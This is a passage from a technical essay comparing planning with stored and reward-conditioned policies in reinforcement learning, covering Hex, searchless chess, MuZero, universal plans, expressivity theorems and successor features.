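Jones also found that an agent with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of the time. If each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won, the player with twice the computation would also win two-thirds of the time. So playing Hex might resemble drawing strategies from a pool and keeping the best, although Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

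Later papers mostly confirm the pattern. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to some of Jones's data and accurately predicted how his agents would do with more search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar benefits from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. But the trade-off between training and search applies only if the agent trained for the game it has to play. If the rules for winning changed, the extra training would have been for the old rules.

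### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far a network could replace a chess engine's search. They used Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days to compute. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates from the position and the move. The transformer plays whichever legal move it scores highest.

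The transformer reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorising positions can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that the training data don't contain. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament among several programs, with its own rating scale:

| Program | Picks a move directly | Rates the position after each move | Searches, 400 rounds |
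|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The middle column shows lookahead with k = 1. Both programs improved with one step of lookahead and improved more with a deeper search. The transformer scored 2,299, which is higher than AlphaZero without search but lower than AlphaZero with search. Stockfish, which produced the transformer's training data, scored 2,711 with the same time limit it had when producing that data, so the transformer didn't fully match it. Comparisons between programs are rough because their training and inputs differ.

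The transformer solved 95.4% of chess puzzles, almost matching the 95.6% that AlphaZero solved with search. Its training method, which Imani and White proposed in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (2018), spreads each target over neighbouring win probabilities instead of counting a single one as correct. *Stop Regressing* (2024) had already reported that this method closed the gap with AlphaZero on puzzles.

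In won positions, the transformer sometimes gave the highest possible score to several moves that led to checkmate, even if one took three moves and another took five. Because it kept no plan from one move to the next, it could switch between winning lines without finishing any of them, and it occasionally drew or lost the game. The researchers fixed this by using Stockfish to choose the move when the top five all looked winning.

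Chess networks that don't use search have kept improving. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a network trained on Stockfish 17's evaluations to choose a move in any position, including ones unlike those in real games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a newer Leela network, and reports that it plays at grandmaster level without search. The games in the paper are weak evidence for that, since they are five wins against one person rated above 2,100.

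The strongest chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. Those ratings come from a list for computer programs, so we can't compare them directly with the transformer's Lichess rating of 2,895.

### Where planning helped MuZero

A program can search during training, during testing, or both. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2021) studied these uses separately in MuZero, which learns its own model. They trained it on eight tasks, including two Atari games, a small version of Pac-Man, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and the control of simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

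| Where MuZero used its full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, with one-step lookahead in training | 46.7% |
| To work out what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes in training | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions when tested | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from planning during training, and MuZero could store the results of that planning in its policy. In a separate comparison, searching at test time added 7.4 percentage points, but it helped a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-jointed pendulum upright. The original MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), had similarly found that longer searches improved play much more in Go than in Ms. Pac-Man.

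Deep search was often unnecessary even during training. Limiting the search tree to two steps still produced a reasonable policy in both Sokoban and Go. Increasing the number of search rounds to 625 at test time, from between 10 and 150 in training, lowered the median score by 4.7 points. With the real simulator in place of the learned model, extra search raised the median score by only about 2 points.

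The value function also caused problems. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which expands every action instead of favoring those with high probability under the policy. Performance collapsed, even with the exact simulator, probably because MuZero had seldom tried the low-probability actions and so had poor value estimates for the resulting states. A planner that picks the highest estimate will then pick the worst overestimates. After the reward function changes, the agent may need exactly those rarely tried actions.

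The researchers also tested agents in Pac-Man mazes unlike those they had trained on. Search with the exact simulator helped, especially when the agents had trained on only a few mazes, but they still did much worse than they would have after training on the new mazes. The rewards worked the same way in every maze, so the experiment tested adaptation to a new layout, not to a new goal.

### When the model is wrong

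A small error in a model grows as the agent looks further ahead, because each prediction starts from the state that the previous one produced. If a model predicts the next state correctly 95% of the time, it predicts 10 steps in a row correctly 60% of the time and 20 steps 36% of the time.

Replanning after each action limits the effect of prediction errors. An agent that carries out a 20-step plan without observing the results may drift further from its predictions at every step. An agent that replans starts from the state it observes, so its earlier prediction errors don't carry over. But it still chooses its next action by comparing k-step predictions, so it will repeat a mistake if its model is consistently wrong. For example, if an animal's map shows a passage where there is a wall, the animal will keep planning routes through the wall until it corrects the map.

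We can add model error to the earlier bound. Suppose the model puts at most a fraction δ of its probability on the wrong next states, the reward function is exact, and all values lie between 0 and V_max. Each predicted step then adds at most δV_max to the error, discounted by how far ahead it is. The error in a lookahead score is at most

γᵏε + δV_max(γ + γ² + … + γᵏ)

As k increases, the stored value matters less and the model matters more. With γ = 0.9, V_max = 10 and ε = 1, the largest possible error is:

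| Model error per step | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 1.35 | 3.28 | 4.07 |

Under these assumptions, looking further ahead improves the guarantee only if the model's error is below about 1.1% per step. After the reward function changes, looking further ahead can help even with a larger model error, because the stored value was learned for the old reward. If ε rises to 10 as a result, then with a model error of 5% per step, the bound falls from 9.45 for one step of lookahead to 5.17 for 20.

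In practice, compounding errors can have a mild effect. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested planners that looked 1, 5 or 15 steps ahead with a learned model in small grid worlds. Performance fell only slightly with longer lookahead, and shortening the lookahead restored it.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) give a statistical reason for looking less far ahead with a poor model, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They shorten the horizon by planning with a smaller discount factor than the one used for evaluation. With a larger discount factor, more policies could be optimal, depending on the model. If the agent has estimated the model from little data, some of these policies will look good only because of chance errors, and the planner is likely to pick one of them.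 This is overfitting, as when a statistician fits a complicated curve to a few points. A shorter horizon ignores some later rewards but reduces the risk of overfitting, because fewer policies could be optimal. As the agent collects more data, the best horizon gets longer.

Planning is subject to the same winner's curse as best-of-n sampling. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, the agent compares about a million sequences. If the errors in their scores were independent and normal, the largest error would be nearly five standard deviations above zero. The real effect is smaller because sequences that share their first steps also share errors.

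### Planning beforehand or when acting

Model error also affects whether an agent does better by planning when it has to act or by updating its stored values beforehand. Alver and Precup compared simple versions of the two. Their decision-time planner simulates taking each action and then following a fixed basic policy, and it picks the action with the best average result. Their background planner works out the optimal policy for the whole model and stores it.

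Within the model, the background planner's policy is always at least as good as the other policy. It is therefore at least as good in reality if the model ranks the two policies correctly, and no better if the model ranks them the wrong way round. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows that errors in the model don't affect the comparison unless they change the ranking.

Grid-world experiments matched this. The decision-time planner did better when the models were badly wrong, because it departed less from its basic policy, while the background planner did better when the models were good. In one test, the researchers moved the goal after 25 episodes, and the agents had to correct their models from experience. The decision-time planner did better at first, but the background planner overtook it as its model improved.

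But when both planners used neural networks and the decision-time planner searched more deeply, it did at least as well as the background planner. Alver and Precup attribute this to how the planners trained their value functions. The decision-time planner used only real experience, while the background planner also used experience simulated by its model, which could be misleading. Trained only on simulated experience, the background planner sometimes never got close to the best policy. When tasks changed, it adapted more slowly than the decision-time planner because its model kept simulating the old tasks for a while. On layouts that neither planner had trained on, the decision-time planner did significantly better because it could still improve on its stored policy as it acted.

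Hamrick and colleagues found, by contrast, that MuZero benefited from planning mainly during training. The two results are compatible. MuZero uses search to improve what it learns from real games, and doesn't train on simulated ones. It also faced the same tasks in most of its tests as in training, so its stored policy needed little adaptation. Both studies used a narrow range of tasks, and Alver and Precup's neural-network experiments covered only one pair of algorithms in simple grid worlds.

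## Why a good policy can be harder to store than the model it follows from

The rules of chess fit on a few pages, while the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search has 270 million parameters. In principle, the rules determine the best move in every position, so a stored policy adds no information to them, but it can take far more space to write down. Several theorems show how large this gap can be.

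### Universal plans and Ginsberg's objection

AI researchers argued about this gap in the late 1980s. A classical planning program worked out a whole sequence of actions and then carried it out, so it could fail if the world changed in the meantime. In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed a universal plan, a reactive policy that specifies in advance an action for every situation. In his example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders around and knocks them over. The robot looks at the blocks, finds its situation in the plan and acts.

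Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), argued that such a plan would usually be too large to store. His argument has four premises:

1. A universal plan always gives an action that the agent can take at once. "Stop and think" doesn't count.
2. The agent has n independent on-off sensors, whose readings are enough to determine the right action. The plan must therefore cover 2ⁿ situations.
3. Only a tiny share of all possible plans have a compact description.
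4. The plans that agents need in interesting environments don't, in general, belong to that tiny share.

If all four hold, an agent in an interesting environment has to do some of its thinking when it acts.

Ginsberg showed by counting that compact plans are rare. Suppose a plan reads n binary sensors and decides only whether to act or wait. It can give either answer in each of 2ⁿ situations, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible plans. Now suppose a circuit of g two-input logic gates stores the plan. There are 16 types of gate, and each gate input comes from one of the g gates or n sensors, as does the circuit's output, so there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g+1) circuits. With 10 sensors, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ plans, and circuits of 60 gates can express fewer than one in a trillion of them. There can be as many circuits as plans only if the circuits have at least 63 gates for 10 sensors, about 31,000 for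 20 and about 20 million for 30.

The count doesn't show which plans agents need, and Ginsberg relied on examples for that. Nine blocks that spell "fruitcake" can be arranged in at least 9! = 362,880 ways. In chess, moving one piece by one square can change the best move, and a universal plan has to cover the opponent's bad replies as well as the good ones. Even in the baby example, the right action can depend on many details. After the baby has moved the first block twice, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and might act differently if it were someone else's baby.

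Ginsberg didn't object to preparing for all the reasonably likely situations. He also accepted approximate plans for tasks like walking or playing a video game, where speed matters more than flexibility. An agent could also store plans for familiar situations and call a planner for the rest, but he thought this stored the results of earlier planning and left the planning problem unsolved. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, similarly defended universal plans as a way to save time by using more space. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) again distinguished plans that cover every situation from plans that store earlier results for some.

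### Chapman's reply

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, pointed out that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions in general. By the same reasoning, vision would require a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images are highly structured, and Chapman expected the relation between what an agent perceives and what it should do to be highly structured too.

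Ginsberg had noticed a similar difficulty, since a computer that runs a planner is also a collection of gates. If the planner is small and fast, copying its wiring once for each step of its computation gives a reasonably small circuit for the policy. So any policy that such a planner can compute is one of the rare compact ones. Ginsberg answered only that people seem able to work out what to do, so machines probably can too.

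Chapman also built a program, Blockhead, that solves the fruitcake problem. It copies any stack of lettered blocks it sees. His demonstration used 45 blocks, with about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a control circuit of only 152 gates.

Blockhead manages this by keeping five markers on the image and sensing only the places they mark. To copy a block, it finds another with the same letter, moves a marker up to the top of the stack above it, and puts the top block on the table. It repeats this until the matching block is clear, then adds that block to the copy. It never has to identify the blocks that were in the way. The markers also act as a memory, so the program can respond differently to identical sensor readings, which a universal plan can't do.

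The 152 gates don't include the visual system that moves the markers and finds the letters. Ginsberg had criticised an earlier solution by Nils Nilsson for leaving too much to the sensors. Nilsson's sensors reported how much of "fruitcake" was already in place and which block to move first, so they did most of the planning. Blockhead's visual system does much less of the task, but Chapman admitted that its internal workings weren't realistic, because it read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation.

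*Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (Nilsson, 1994) describes compact programs that leave some computation until the agent acts. One steers a robot with three rules: if it is at the destination, stop; if it is facing the destination, move forward; otherwise, turn. These rules work for any starting point and destination in open space because the robot keeps recomputing the direction as it moves. A table of actions would need a separate entry for every combination of position, heading and destination. Nilsson regarded filling in the destination at run time as a rudimentary form of planning.

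### Small, fast and complete

Blockhead doesn't try to use as few moves as possible. Bart Selman proved in 1994 that, for some block-stacking goals, a universal plan that always uses the fewest possible moves can't be both small and fast, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. "Small" and "fast" mean that the plan's size and running time, respectively, grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

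Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), proved a stronger result that also depends on a standard conjecture. In some environments, no small and fast universal plan can reach the goal from every state where that is possible, even if the plan is allowed to take a roundabout route.

Jonsson and Bäckström's proof uses 3SAT, a famous hard problem about n on-off switches. Each condition in a list names three switch positions and requires at least one of them. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. They turn this into a planning task in which the agent permanently sets each switch, then ticks off the conditions that are met. A single environment contains every possible condition on n switches, and those that don't belong to the current problem are already ticked in the starting state. A universal plan for this environment would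 therefore solve every 3SAT problem with n switches. If that plan were small and fast, a small circuit could solve them all too, which complexity theorists think very unlikely.

The task is easy if the policy doesn't have to be both small and fast. A huge decision tree can store the right action for every state and let the agent look it up quickly. Alternatively, a small program can compute a shortest plan, take its first action and start again in the new state. This program needs little memory, but in the hardest cases it may take exponentially long to choose an action.

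A planner that replans after every action has to choose shortest plans, or it may never finish. Suppose the goal is to turn on lamp p, and lamp q doesn't matter. When q is on, the planner plans to turn q off and then p on, and when q is off, it plans to turn q on and then p on. Both plans reach the goal, but an agent that takes one step and replans will switch q on and off forever.

Memory helped Blockhead, but it doesn't seem to be a general solution. Selman also studied universal plans with an internal state, and Jonsson and Bäckström describe his results as "not encouraging".

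### An environment made of binary digits

Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a gap between model and policy that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. In their environment, the state s is a single number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and the agent has two actions. Let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The transitions are:

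- Action 0: s′ = 2s mod 1
- Action 1: s′ = 2s + 2^(−H) mod 1

"Mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever s is at least 1/2, and taking action 1 subtracts 2(γ^(H−1) − γ^H) from the reward.

The environment is easier to understand with the state s written in binary. Doubling a binary number shifts its digits one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal. The agent gets its reward when s is at least 1/2, which is exactly when the first digit after the point is 1. Action 0 shifts the digits and discards the first. Action 1 does the same and then adds 1 to digit H of the new state. If that digit was 0, it becomes 1, moves left one place per step and eventually brings a reward.

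Digit H of the new state was digit H + 1 of the old one. The best policy is therefore to take action 1 if digit H + 1 is 0, and action 0 if it is 1.

If H = 4, then γ = 0.75, and action 1 adds 1/16 and lowers the reward by 0.21. Suppose the agent starts at s = 0.625, which is 0.10100 in binary. The fifth digit is 0, so the agent should take action 1. The table compares the best policy with always taking action 0.

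| Step | State, best policy | Reward | State, always action 0 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1010 | 0.79 | 0.1010 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0101 | −0.21 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1011 | 0.79 | 0.1000 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0111 | −0.21 | 0.0000 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1111 | 0.79 | 0.0000 | 0 |

From step 4 on, the best policy receives a reward of 0.79 at every step and the other receives nothing. The best policy's discounted total is 1.98, compared with 1.56 for the other. Each use of action 1 subtracts 0.21 from the reward and brings a reward of 1 four steps later, which is worth 0.75⁴ = 0.32 when the agent chooses.

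If the fifth digit is already 1, action 1 turns it into a 0 and carries a 1 to the fourth digit. If the fourth digit was 0, a reward arrives one step sooner, which gains the agent 0.75³ − 0.75⁴ = 0.11, less than the 0.21 it gave up by taking the action. If the fourth digit was 1, the carry goes further and the agent loses even more.

The fifth digit changes every 1/32 as s increases from 0 to 1, so the best action alternates across 32 intervals. The transitions are much simpler, since the graph of s′ against s has two straight pieces for action 0 and three for action 1, with breaks at 15/32 and 31/32. For any H, the transitions need at most three pieces per action, while the best policy needs 2^(H+1). With γ = 0.99, H is 100 and the policy has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ pieces. The optimal value function is a fractal, which no finite number of straight pieces can reproduce exactly.

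### How much a coarser policy loses

A policy with a single piece, which always takes action 0, gets about 73% of the optimal reward when H is large. It earns 0.5 per step on average. The best policy also earns about 0.5 per step at first, but after H steps the digits it has set reach the front and it earns nearly 1.

Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal reward needs a number of pieces that grows at least as fast as e^(cH)/H, for some constant c above zero.

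A policy that takes the same action throughout an interval of width 2^(−H) is wrong in half of it, because digit H + 1 is 0 in one half and 1 in the other. For large H, each mistake loses at least about 0.37, the discounted value of a reward H steps away, so the average loss across the interval is about 0.18. The proof counts this loss in only half of the intervals, which leaves a loss of about 0.09 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1. The agent can't avoid the loss by staying in states where its policy is right, because a policy with few pieces leaves the states spread almost evenly. The argument requires H to be above 500, or γ above 0.998, so the 92% figure doesn't apply to small cases like H = 4.

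The theorem rules out neural networks with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows only as a power of H. A standard network with one hidden layer of d neurons can produce at most d + 1 straight pieces. Adding layers can multiply the number of pieces, so a network whose depth grows with H might represent the policy. Dong and colleagues tried networks whose layers imitate successive steps of planning, but found them hard to train even in a small environment.

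Lookahead reduces the number of pieces that the agent has to store. If the agent looks k steps ahead with the exact transitions, it can play optimally with a value function of 2^(H−k+1) pieces, which is fewer by a factor of 2^k. With H = 4 and k = 3, it needs four pieces instead of 32, because the digit that matters has moved three places forward by the end of the lookahead. But each extra step of lookahead halves the storage and doubles the work of a planner that compares every sequence of actions.

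### How often the gap appears

Dong and colleagues generated environments at random to find out whether such gaps occur outside a specially designed one. Each had a state between 0 and 1, two actions, transitions with at most four straight pieces and a horizon of 10 steps. Among 1,000 fully random environments, 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. With a semi-random method that made the transitions fluctuate more, 68.7% of environments had policies with more than 1,000 pieces. Complicated policies are therefore fairly common in this family, but they were the majority only when the researchers favoured transitions likely to produce them.

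They then trained agents in one environment whose optimal policy had 765 pieces and whose optimal value function had about 40,000. DQN, a standard method that fits a network to the value function, didn't get close to the optimal reward even with 16,384 neurons and a million practice runs. Adding three steps of lookahead with a learned model brought it close. Dong and colleagues attribute DQN's failure to the network's limited capacity. That is plausible for the value function, but a network of that size could represent a simpler function that picks the same actions as the 765-piece policy. So the network may have been large enough for the policy, and the training method may have failed to find it.

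The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker still. Dong and colleagues added four steps of lookahead to agents that control simulated bodies, which helped considerably with a humanoid but little in simpler environments. They also searched several robotics tasks for an optimal value function that a large enough network couldn't represent, and found none. With enough training, networks matched the best known performance on these tasks. Lookahead helped the agents learn from less experience, but gave no benefit once training had converged.

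A model can also be harder to store than the policy that follows from it. Dong and colleagues note that part of the state may change in a complicated way without affecting the reward. If leaves blew around the four-box maze, a model that predicted every leaf's movement would be enormous, but the policy for reaching the water would still be two turns.

### Circuits for models, policies and values

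Whether a policy counts as complicated also depends on how we measure complexity. If the agent received s as a string of binary digits, it could follow the best policy in Dong and colleagues' environment just by reading digit H + 1. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, object that counting linear pieces isn't a fundamental measure and doesn't apply to functions in general. They instead count a function as simple if circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length.

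Their first example has a state of n bits. Each action flips two of them, and the agent gets a reward whenever all the bits are 0. Simple circuits can compute both the next state and the reward. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward from 1010 but not from 1110. The optimal value is therefore above zero exactly when the number of 1s is even. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that no fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size can check this for every n, so the optimal value function has no simple circuit.

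But the agent doesn't need the value function to act well here. It can flip any two 1s at a time until fewer than two remain. If one is left, the reward was out of reach from the start. A fixed-depth circuit can find two 1s, so the best policy is as simple as the model. The value function's complexity also depends on the fixed depth, because circuits that get slightly deeper as n grows can use few gates to check whether the number of 1s is even. Zhu and colleagues also define a broader class of environments and prove that nearly all of them have simple models and complicated value functions.

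They also trained networks on simulated bodies and found consistently smaller errors for the transitions and rewards than for the optimal value function. This supports their claim about values but doesn't show that the best policies are hard to represent.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, treat policies and values separately. They construct two families of environments:

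| Family | Model | Optimal policy | Optimal value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on 3SAT | Simple | As hard as 3SAT | As hard as 3SAT |
| Built on evaluating a circuit | Simple | Simple | Probably needs many steps in sequence |

In the 3SAT family, a small circuit can check a finished setting of the switches, but choosing the right setting requires solving the 3SAT problem. In the other family, the best action at each step is easy to compute, but finding the value requires computing the output of a given circuit gate by gate. Similarly, a person adding a long column of figures knows what to do next without knowing the total.

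Feng and Zhong suggest a possible ranking in which models are the simplest to represent, followed by policies and then value functions. The ranking describes the environments they built, but it doesn't fit the maze full of leaves. The circuit-evaluation family gives an agent that acts on a stored policy no reason to plan, since the policy takes no more space than the model.

### Planning time and learning

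All these results compare the space needed to represent a model, a policy or a value function, not the time needed to get from a model to an action. In the 3SAT environments, an agent with a perfect model still has to solve 3SAT before it can act well, and may run out of time. In Dong and colleagues' environment with H = 100, an exhaustive search would have to check about 10³⁰ sequences of 100 actions. An agent that recognises the pattern in the digits can avoid that search, but then it can also store the pattern as a short rule and stop planning.

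A simple description also doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn the model accurately enough to plan with it. Zhu and colleagues and Feng and Zhong both suggest that simpler functions take less data to learn, which might explain why agents that learn models often need less experience. Dong and colleagues also prove that learning a value function with a neural network can take exponentially many samples in their environment. But planning there requires great precision because every step doubles any error in the state, so an error of one part in a million grows to more than half the full range in 19 steps. A stored policy is just as sensitive to errors in the observed state, since it has to read digit H + 1 of that state.

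In the humanoid task, looking somewhat more than four steps ahead slightly increased the reward, but looking 16 steps ahead worked badly. Dong and colleagues suspect this was because errors in the learned model built up. When the planner used the exact simulator instead, lookahead improved performance in most of the tasks they tried, but the learned model didn't always match that improvement.

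## Reactive policies that are told the reward function

The animal with a memorised route for each need suggests a general objection to planning. If designers gave a reactive policy the reward function as an extra input, and trained it until it acted well for every reward function that could occur, it would get the full benefit of adapting to the reward function without looking ahead. Planning would be worth its extra computation only where such a policy is too large to store, is too hard to train, or acts badly for some reward functions.

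### The size of a lookup table

The simplest reward-conditioned policy is a table with one entry for each combination of reward function and junction. Suppose any set of boxes in the four-box maze may pay a reward of 1. Each box either pays or doesn't, so there are 2⁴ = 16 reward functions, and with three junctions the table has 48 entries. A map needs only six, which record where each of the two turns leads from each junction. More forks widen the gap quickly:

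| Levels of forks | Boxes | Reward functions | Junctions | Entries in the table | Transitions in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 7 | 1,792 | 14 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 15 | 983,040 | 30 |

If the boxes can pay any amount, there are infinitely many reward functions, so no table can list them all. This adds to the problem Dong and colleagues found, which is that the best policy for even one reward function is much larger than the model.

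But a learned function doesn't have to be a table. Three rules give a best turn under all 16 reward functions:

- At A, turn left if the food box or the water box pays, and otherwise right.
- At B, turn left if the food box pays, and otherwise right.
- At C, turn left if the salt box pays, and otherwise right.

In the maze with eight boxes, seven such rules replace 1,792 entries. This fits Chapman's reply to Ginsberg that the functions an agent needs tend to have structure.

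The rules are short because they use the layout of the maze. Someone who had never seen the maze could map it by checking which way the policy turns when only one box gives a reward. For example, if only the salt box gives a reward, the policy turns right at A and left at C, so the salt must be at the end of that path. If the boxes give different rewards, the rule at A has to compare the larger of the food and water rewards with the larger of the salt and warmth rewards, which is the comparison a planner makes.

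### One value function for many goals

Designers can train a single network to estimate Q(s, a, g), the return from taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal g as well as possible. Tom Schaul and colleagues popularised this approach in 2015. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent takes an action and records the state before it, the action and the state after it.
2. The designer picks a goal g and scores the recorded step by that goal's reward function.
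3. The network moves its estimate of Q(s, a, g) towards that score plus γ times its highest estimate for the next state under g.

The designer can reuse the same recorded step for every goal. If a hungry animal wanders into the water box, it gets no reward, but the trip still shows that turning right at B is worth 1 to a thirsty animal. To act, the agent evaluates the network once for each available action and chooses the action with the highest value.

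A network trained this way can do well on goals that resemble its training goals, but the training doesn't ensure that it is right about others. For example, an animal might practise with food, water and salt as goals, and then need warmth. Its network has never received warmth as a goal, so its estimates depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

### Successor features

A second design stores predictions of what will happen and scores them later. Peter Dayan proposed the basic idea in 1993, and André Barreto and colleagues developed this version in 2017. The designer chooses features φ, a list of numbers that describes each step, and assumes that every reward function is a weighted sum of them, R = φ·w. In the maze, each box can have a feature that is 1 when the animal enters that box and 0 otherwise. A thirsty animal then has the weights w = (0, 1, 0, 0).

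For a stored policy π, the successor features ψ are the features the agent expects to collect from now on, with later ones discounted:

ψ(s, a; π) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Multiplying by w turns the features into rewards, so the value of an action under any weights is

Q(s, a; π, w) = ψ(s, a; π)·w

The agent learns ψ once. When the reward function changes, the agent only has to change w. If w isn't given, the agent can fit it to the scores of a few sample states.

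This gives the value of an old policy under a new reward function, but the old policy may be a poor one. The agent can improve on it by storing several policies and taking the action with the highest value under any of them:

a = argmax over a′ of max over i of ψ(s, a′; πᵢ)·w

Suppose the animal has stored one policy that always turns left and another that always turns right. This table shows the box that ψ predicts for each first turn:

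| First turn | Then always left | Then always right |
|---|---|---|
| Left at A | Food | Water |
| Right at A | Salt | Warmth |
| Left at B | Food | Food |
| Right at B | Water | Water |
| Left at C | Salt | Salt |
| Right at C | Warmth | Warmth |

When the animal is thirsty, only "left at A, then always right" is predicted to reach water, so at A turning left scores 1 and turning right scores 0. At B, turning right scores 1. The animal reaches the water, although neither stored policy would have taken it there from A. A first turn in either direction, followed by one of the two policies, can reach every box, so the rule leads to the best box whatever the four weights are.

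Predicting four features for each of six turns under two policies takes 48 numbers. The lookup table for the same maze also has 48 entries, but it handles only rewards of 0 and 1. In the maze with eight boxes, four well-chosen policies are enough, and their predictions take 448 numbers, compared with 1,792 entries in the table.

Barreto and colleagues proved that this rule never does worse than any of the stored policies, provided the predictions are exact, but it can still fall well short of the best policy. Suppose the animal has stored only "always left", and warmth is worth 1 while food is worth 0.2. The animal predicts that turning left at A leads to food, which scores 0.2, and that turning right leads to salt, which scores 0. It therefore goes left and gets 0.2 instead of 1.

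The method also can't represent a reward that isn't a weighted sum of the features. If the animal's only features were "a box on the left side" and "a box on the right side", the closest it could come to valuing water would be to value both left-hand boxes equally, so it would turn left at A and then have to guess between them.

Successor features also adapt poorly when transitions change. If someone swaps the food and the water, an animal with a map corrects two transitions. An animal with successor features has to relearn six predictions, because those for both turns at B and the left turn at A become wrong under both stored policies. Psychologists have used this weakness to test whether people rely on such predictions.

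An agent with successor features is hard to classify as either reactive or deliberative. It uses the current reward function to compare several candidates, so it deliberates in Sourbut's sense. But it doesn't consult a model when it acts, because it made its predictions during training.

### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first explores without a reward function, then receives one and has to act well without further practice or planning. Successor features can do this if someone has chosen suitable features. Forward–backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, also learn the features.

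Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If rewards depend only on the state reached, the value of an action is the sum of M(s, a, s′)R(s′) over all states s′. A large environment has far too many pairs of states to list, so the method trains two networks, F and B, whose outputs are short vectors:

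M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′)

The vector z labels a policy, namely the one that always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. Training makes F predict where that policy will go, for many values of z. When a reward function R arrives, the agent computes

z_R = sum over s′ of R(s′)B(s′)

and follows the policy with that label. To see why this works, put the approximation of M into the formula for the value of an action. The result is F(s, a, z_R)·z_R, which is exactly the quantity that the policy maximises. So at every state the policy takes the action that is best by its own values, and a policy with that property is optimal.

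In practice the agent estimates z_R from a sample of states that it scores with R, then acts reactively. The approximation is exact only if the vectors are long enough. With shorter vectors, the agent can't distinguish some reward functions. If B gave the food box and the water box the same vector, hunger and thirst would produce the same z_R, and the animal would make the same turns for both.

In a 2023 comparison in simulation, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier found that the method reached about 85% of the performance of agents trained on each task separately, if the exploration data were good. In 2025, researchers at Meta combined it with recordings of human movement to control a simulated humanoid, which could pursue new reward functions without retraining.

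A planner that learns its model can also have trouble with goals far from its training. The benchmark *AnyGoal* (2026) tests whether learned models still predict well when a new goal leads to new combinations of familiar states and actions. For instance, an animal trained only while hungry may know junction B and have turned right elsewhere, without ever having turned right at B. A diverse set of models had difficulty with such combinations. *AnyGoal* suggests that a model may learn shortcuts from the behaviour in its training data instead of learning what each action does. This weakens one argument for planning, since a learned model doesn't automatically work for every goal that the agent can score.

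### Goals given in words

A language model with its goal in the prompt is also a reward-conditioned policy, at least when it answers without writing out alternatives. Zhu explains how training on text could produce the ability to act on such goals. Internet text describes events, actions and their consequences. The words that follow a situation and an aim may describe an action, so learning to predict them teaches a policy. The words that follow a situation and an action may describe the result, which teaches a model of the environment. Text may also describe a result first and then the action that caused it.

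A prompt can also describe a change in the environment, such as a blocked corridor, which gives a language model an advantage over successor features. But a prompt leaves much of the goal unspecified, and the model has to fill in the rest from what similar texts usually meant. The model is most likely to get the goal wrong when the user wants something unusual.

### What a capable policy has to contain

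The three rules for the maze contained its map. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that something similar holds in general, including when actions have uncertain results.

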